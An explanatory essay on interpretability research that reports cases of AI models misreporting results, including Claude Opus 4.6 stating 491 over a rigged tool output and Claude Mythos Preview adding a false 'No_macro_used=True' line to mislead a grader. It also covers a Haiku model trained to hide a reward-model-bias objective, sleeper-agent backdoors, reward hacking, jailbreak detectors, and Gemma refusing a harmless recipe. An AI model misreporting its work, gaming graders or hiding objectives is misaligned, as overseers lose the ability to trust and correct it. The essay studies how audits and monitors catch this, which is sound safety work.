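Two of the three experiments taught Google's model Gemma a new word for a human concept. In one, the word made Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length. In the other, Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of having found the number after 100 attempts was only about 20 percent, compared with 69 percent after ten random guesses. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses far more varied.

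The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them itself, and the researchers trained a word, which we call "good-M", on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely good-M" answers and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good-M" ones. When asked for an extremely not good-M tiramisu recipe, the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The refusal was a useful clue because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

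This experiment still relied partly on a human concept, because Gemma was scoring the quality of its answers. The word refers to how Gemma applies that concept. To name a concept that people lack, researchers would need to choose the training examples another way, perhaps by how strongly they activate an unexplained feature.

Researchers also have to find out what a new word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks the model, using questions such as what kinds of responses the word describes. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the model's replies identified that behaviour. Some questions produced nothing useful, though, and a fluent reply could be a confabulation. Researchers can check a definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaves the same way, but the definition is still in ordinary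 language.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model. By that standard, "good-M" may succeed even if it raises Gemma's scores through a process largely unrelated to how Gemma normally judges an answer.

Ayonrinde has proposed teaching people a model's concepts as part of explaining the model. For a language model, the lessons could resemble the chess puzzles. A learner would see passages one at a time, guess whether an unlabelled feature is active, and then see the answer. If people improved on new passages, they would have learned something about the feature, whether or not they could describe it. If they didn't improve, they might only need more examples or a better teacher. Scores fell on two of the chess ideas, but each grandmaster saw only about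 four test puzzles per idea, so the drop is not evidence that those ideas are untranslatable.

### The same concept or the same answers

A grandmaster who learns to choose AlphaZero's moves may have learned its concept or a different rule that leads to the same moves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare an unusual pawn advance. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

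A player could do well on the test puzzles by following the rule "play a quiet move that improves your position instead of the obvious move". Every puzzle was an example of the idea being taught, so the test could not show whether a player would apply the rule where it didn't apply. A better test would include similar positions in which AlphaZero prefers the obvious move.

Changing the position would be more informative still. In the bishop puzzle, the queen sacrifice loses if Black's pawn is still on its original square. A player who has understood the plan should reject the sacrifice in that position, while one who has only learned that AlphaZero tends to play surprising sacrifices might play it. Researchers could make many such changes, measure how each one affects the direction v, and check whether the player's judgement changes with it. This would test the player's understanding on interventions,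 as researchers would test any other proposed explanation of the network.

If a player passed every test of this kind, we could reasonably say that the player had learned what AlphaZero's concept is about, just as two people share the concept of a fork in chess if they agree about which positions contain one. Passing would not show that the player's brain encodes the concept as AlphaZero does, or that AlphaZero treats it as a single unit. The researchers chose to look for a single direction, and a different search might have divided the same knowledge differently.

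## How legible descriptions can mislead safety decisions

A grandmaster who learns the wrong rule from AlphaZero's puzzles may lose a few games, but a wrong description matters more when people use it to decide whether to release a model, what to monitor or which parts to change. The description can leave out something that has no human name, treat mechanisms that only look alike as one, split one mechanism into several, or add connotations such as motive and feeling.

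### Missing words and merged mechanisms

Omissions are hard to notice because an incomplete description can read as smoothly as a complete one. For example, the automatic label for the neuron that adds "John" to a model's output didn't mention John, but Shone and Dunlap could supply the missing word. There is no known case of a label misleading a safety decision by omitting a concept that people had no word for. This is only slightly reassuring, since researchers could hardly document such a case without first finding a way to describe the concept.

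*Unlearning* is a documented case of joining. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and call the knowledge unlearned if the model's score on a related test falls. But the score can fall whether training removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from using it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge. Someone who took "unlearned" to mean "removed" might think it safe to publish such a model's weights, although other people could then look for ways to bring the knowledge back.

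### Motives and feelings

Ordinary words for a model's behavior often imply a reason for it. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) referred to deception.

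Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the references to deception as a sign that the model had registered a mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, because the references appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. They then used a separate method to trace which sparse autoencoder features had influenced the answer. The model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and this earlier answer influenced what it reported more than the tool's result did.

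The tracing explains where 491 came from, but not why the model left out the conflict. The timing is also weak evidence, because NLA explanations can miss a suspicion even right next to where a model openly states it. "Registered a mismatch" is the more cautious description, but it may be incomplete. A reviewer who just searched the explanations for "deception" would have concluded much more than the evidence supports.

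Some of this vocabulary may come from the warm start, in which an NLA learns to imitate Claude's descriptions of texts. The researchers asked Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. To limit the problem, they mostly used ordinary documents at this stage, because a chat would contain an assistant whose thoughts Claude might try to guess.

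Researchers can add connotations too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as appearing "increasingly frustrated" when it kept answering 48 although its own working led to 24. They suspected that it had memorised training problems with wrong answers, which could explain the error whether or not the model had anything like a feeling. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The title attributes knowledge to models, but the summary describes an internal signal that accompanies the behaviour. A signal could accompany reward hacking for other reasons, such as tracking how unusual the model's code is.

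Sometimes evidence outside the explanations supports the motive they describe. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. The line is clearly false from the script alone, and it is hard to think of another purpose for it. In the arithmetic case, there was much less outside evidence of deception.

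### Many symptoms, one cause

Researchers described one neuron as detecting two unrelated things, cats and cars. If Cammarata is right that it detects V shapes, this is a well-known case of splitting, in which one feature is described as several. Cammarata thinks such mistakes helped convince much of the field that networks need untangling, but no safety decision is known to have depended on this neuron. Splitting would matter for safety if an auditor found dozens of odd behaviors in a model and treated them as separate faults when they had one cause.

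Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find such a cause in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. To give the model this objective, researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide this.

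The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and, depending on the run, use a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or a search of the training data. To win, it had to show in its report that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until the resulting grades matched their own for 22 reports.

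According to Anthropic, agents that had an NLA but no training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Even if every label were correct, a list of them would leave out what the biases had in common. In successful runs, the NLA explanations described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The NLA helped agents connect the biases they found, but it didn't help them find many more.

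The comparison doesn't show that sparse autoencoders must miss such a concept, because agents in an earlier study succeeded with one trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents. This time, the researchers trained both tools on general text without those documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already reflected the fake documents. The half that writes explanations may therefore have drawn the connection from its own weights rather than from the activation.

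This distinction matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters for the claim that the model was representing reward-model bias while it wrote a recipe. One way to check would be to run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the NLA.

The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers trained both tools on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models in their tests, though they often mentioned specific biases. An auditor who had chosen the later layer would have read fluent explanations of separate biases, with no sign that anything was missing. In a real audit, there would be no earlier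 work on the hidden objective to guide the choice of layer.

Sometimes the agents didn't need to look inside the model. When they could search only the first-stage documents, they often typed "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. They did worse when they could also search the second-stage data, because they expected the fault to be there and spent most of their time searching that data.

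A win rate of 12 percent may be less useful than it sounds, because the grader had the right answer. If ten runs were independent, there would be about a 72 percent chance that at least one found the cause, but an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would have to work out which of the ten different reports to believe.

### Sudden switches of language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in other languages, a fault nobody had planted. The NLA explanations suggested that the model suspected the user was a non-native speaker whose first language was, for example, "really" Russian. To check that this was more than a stray detail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the languages mentioned in the explanations of five transcripts, where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each case, the correct language appeared in the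 explanations well before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

The switch to Russian did not depend on the word "vodka" either, since the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

These checks are good evidence that the activations contained information about the language the model was about to use, but they don't show how the model acquired the habit. The evidence for that came from the training data, where the researchers found the faulty examples they had suspected, which paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Those examples would have been equally good evidence if a hunch had led the researchers to look for them.

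The data also support the explanations only in part. A model trained on such pairs could learn that English with certain traces of translation tends to come before a reply in Russian, without suspecting anything about the user. To show that the faulty examples caused the switches, researchers could repair them, retrain the model and see whether the switches stopped. Even if they did, it would remain unclear whether "suspects" was the right word.

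### Detecting harmful requests

A classifier that detects harmful requests has to work on attacks its designers haven't seen. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether readable features help with this. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent and tested them on new *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some classifiers were linear probes that could use the whole activation, while others could use only a few sparse autoencoder features.

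The classifiers with a few features did worse on new jailbreaks than the ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought classifiers with a few features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

One possible reason is that features that look easy to interpret often fail to activate on cases that fit their labels. This can result from *feature absorption*, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broader feature's cases. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for harmful requests and another for requests about poison. Because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once, the broader feature may stop activating on requests about poison. Everything that activates it would still be a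 harmful request, so a person reading those examples would have no reason to doubt the label. But an alarm based on this feature would miss harmful requests about poison.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic objects that the experiment didn't really test whether sparse autoencoders find the model's concepts, because even a perfect set of features might not make a classifier work better on new inputs. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may use. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replies that the size of the gap is still evidence against the features. He thinks either the autoencoders were poor or "harmful intent" isn't one of the model's concepts.

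Another participant in that discussion imagined that the model has a concept of "schmarmful intent" that correlates at 0.98 with what people mean by harmful intent. A small difference like this can matter a great deal on new inputs. Suppose a test contains 1,000 prompts, including 20 jailbreaks, and the feature misses half of the jailbreaks but classifies every other prompt correctly. Its accuracy is 99 percent on this test, but could be 50 percent on a new set made up entirely of jailbreaks.

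The feature might still faithfully describe how the model sorts prompts. A comment on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* raises the possibility that sparse autoencoders "faithfully capture the model's ontology and not the things we want". If so, a feature could help predict when the model will refuse a request but be bad at detecting which requests people consider harmful. The two tasks require different tests, and a label such as "harmful intent" makes it easy to confuse them.

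*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), however, found that probes on sparse autoencoder features did better than probes on raw activations when the feature probes used each feature's highest value in the text. This can help when only a small part of a prompt is harmful. If a feature has a value of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 199, its average is 0.05 but its maximum is 10. So the DeepMind result shows that readable features aren't necessarily reliable on new attacks, but not that sparse autoencoders are always worse.

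In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic ran a test that depended more directly on labels. They chose individual neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, its automatic description and the words it adds to the output. They used these neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

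This suggests that the descriptions contain information that carries over to a task nobody had fitted them to. They could be especially helpful when labelled examples don't exist yet. But beating a keyword search is a modest standard for an alarm, and someone who can collect labelled examples should usually train a classifier. With either approach, the alarm still needs testing on attacks unlike the ones its designers used.

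### Is it enough for a description to be useful?

Researchers who already get good results from a tool may see little point in asking whether its descriptions are strictly correct. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, but now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less by reading it. Investigators also need to explain past incidents, including models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

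Marks had earlier defended a similar attitude, arguing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. Marks doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate descriptions would add much more value. Many people had been excited about sparse autoencoders because they hoped for such descriptions, and Marks accepts that they have good reason to be disappointed.

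People can measure usefulness only on problems they know how to check. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A "fish" detector that relied on fingers would be useful for sorting anglers' photographs, but its success there would be no evidence that it works on photographs taken under water. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", which is a much higher standard than success on a familiar task.

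Work on backdoors shows that success at one task may not carry over to another. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes models trained to misbehave when given a secret trigger. Simple probes predicted when these models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that they would rank a random case of misbehaviour above a random harmless case more than 99 times in 100. The researchers built the probes from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger.

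In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from the same kind of questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model won't know the trigger. So a direction that is excellent for detecting misbehaviour can be useless for preventing it, and calling it "the misbehaviour direction" would be misleading.

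In reply to the worry about unfamiliar problems, Marks estimates that only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated, and that more comes from cases where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it has worked out, or the answer it expects a person to believe. If the person is right about every question in the training set, both strategies produce the same answers, so no amount of that data can show which strategy the model is using, but a description of its mechanisms might.

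This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it weakens the argument that usefulness is enough. If the available data can't distinguish the two strategies, researchers can't use them to check whether a description matches the right one. They would need other evidence, such as results from interventions that affect the two strategies differently.

In Marks's own example, researchers used readable features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions from their biographies, without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that the method would work on a harder one. Another participant also doubted that such cases would arise often, since people could usually create the missing data with the same effort they put into interpretability.

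### Matching the evidence to the use

A description that only suggests what to investigate needs little validation, as long as someone can check the idea in another way. The NLA explanations of the language switches met this standard, because a wrong guess would have led only to a wasted search through the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to ideas that appear without prompting. They also trained models to answer questions about activations, and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about 10 percent. A question can also suggest its own answer, so an answer that seems to come from the activation may be a guess based on the question.

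Researchers need to measure a monitor's error rates on the kind of text it will be used on, including attempts to evade it. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes how researchers find features in worrying transcripts, such as distress or awareness of being tested, and then use them as probes on other transcripts. Such a probe can be useful even if its label is wrong. A "distress" feature that really tracks repeated failure may still pick out the conversations that someone should read. But whoever reads them should treat "distress" as only the feature's name, and look for separate evidence before concluding that the model is suffering.

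Compute requirements also limit which tools can serve as monitors. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running one on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only a simple calculation for each activation.

An engineer who wants to change a model based on a feature's label needs evidence about what the feature does, because a feature that detects a concept well may have no useful effect when used for steering. The engineer also has to check what else the change affects. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

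Certifying that a model is safe needs the strongest evidence, because it depends on what the tools failed to find. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models have a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 15 percent of these (the best rate in the Haiku experiment without training data) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The audit would flag 510 models, of which only 15 would have a hidden objective. Among the 9,490 models that passed, 85 would have one, or about 0.9 percent. The figure was 1 percent before the audit, so a pass would barely change a regulator's estimate of the risk.

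If the audit detected 99 percent of hidden objectives, with the same false alarm rate, only about 0.01 percent of the models that passed would have one. A regulator could reasonably rely on that result, but only if the 99 percent detection rate also held for objectives unlike those researchers had planted to measure it.
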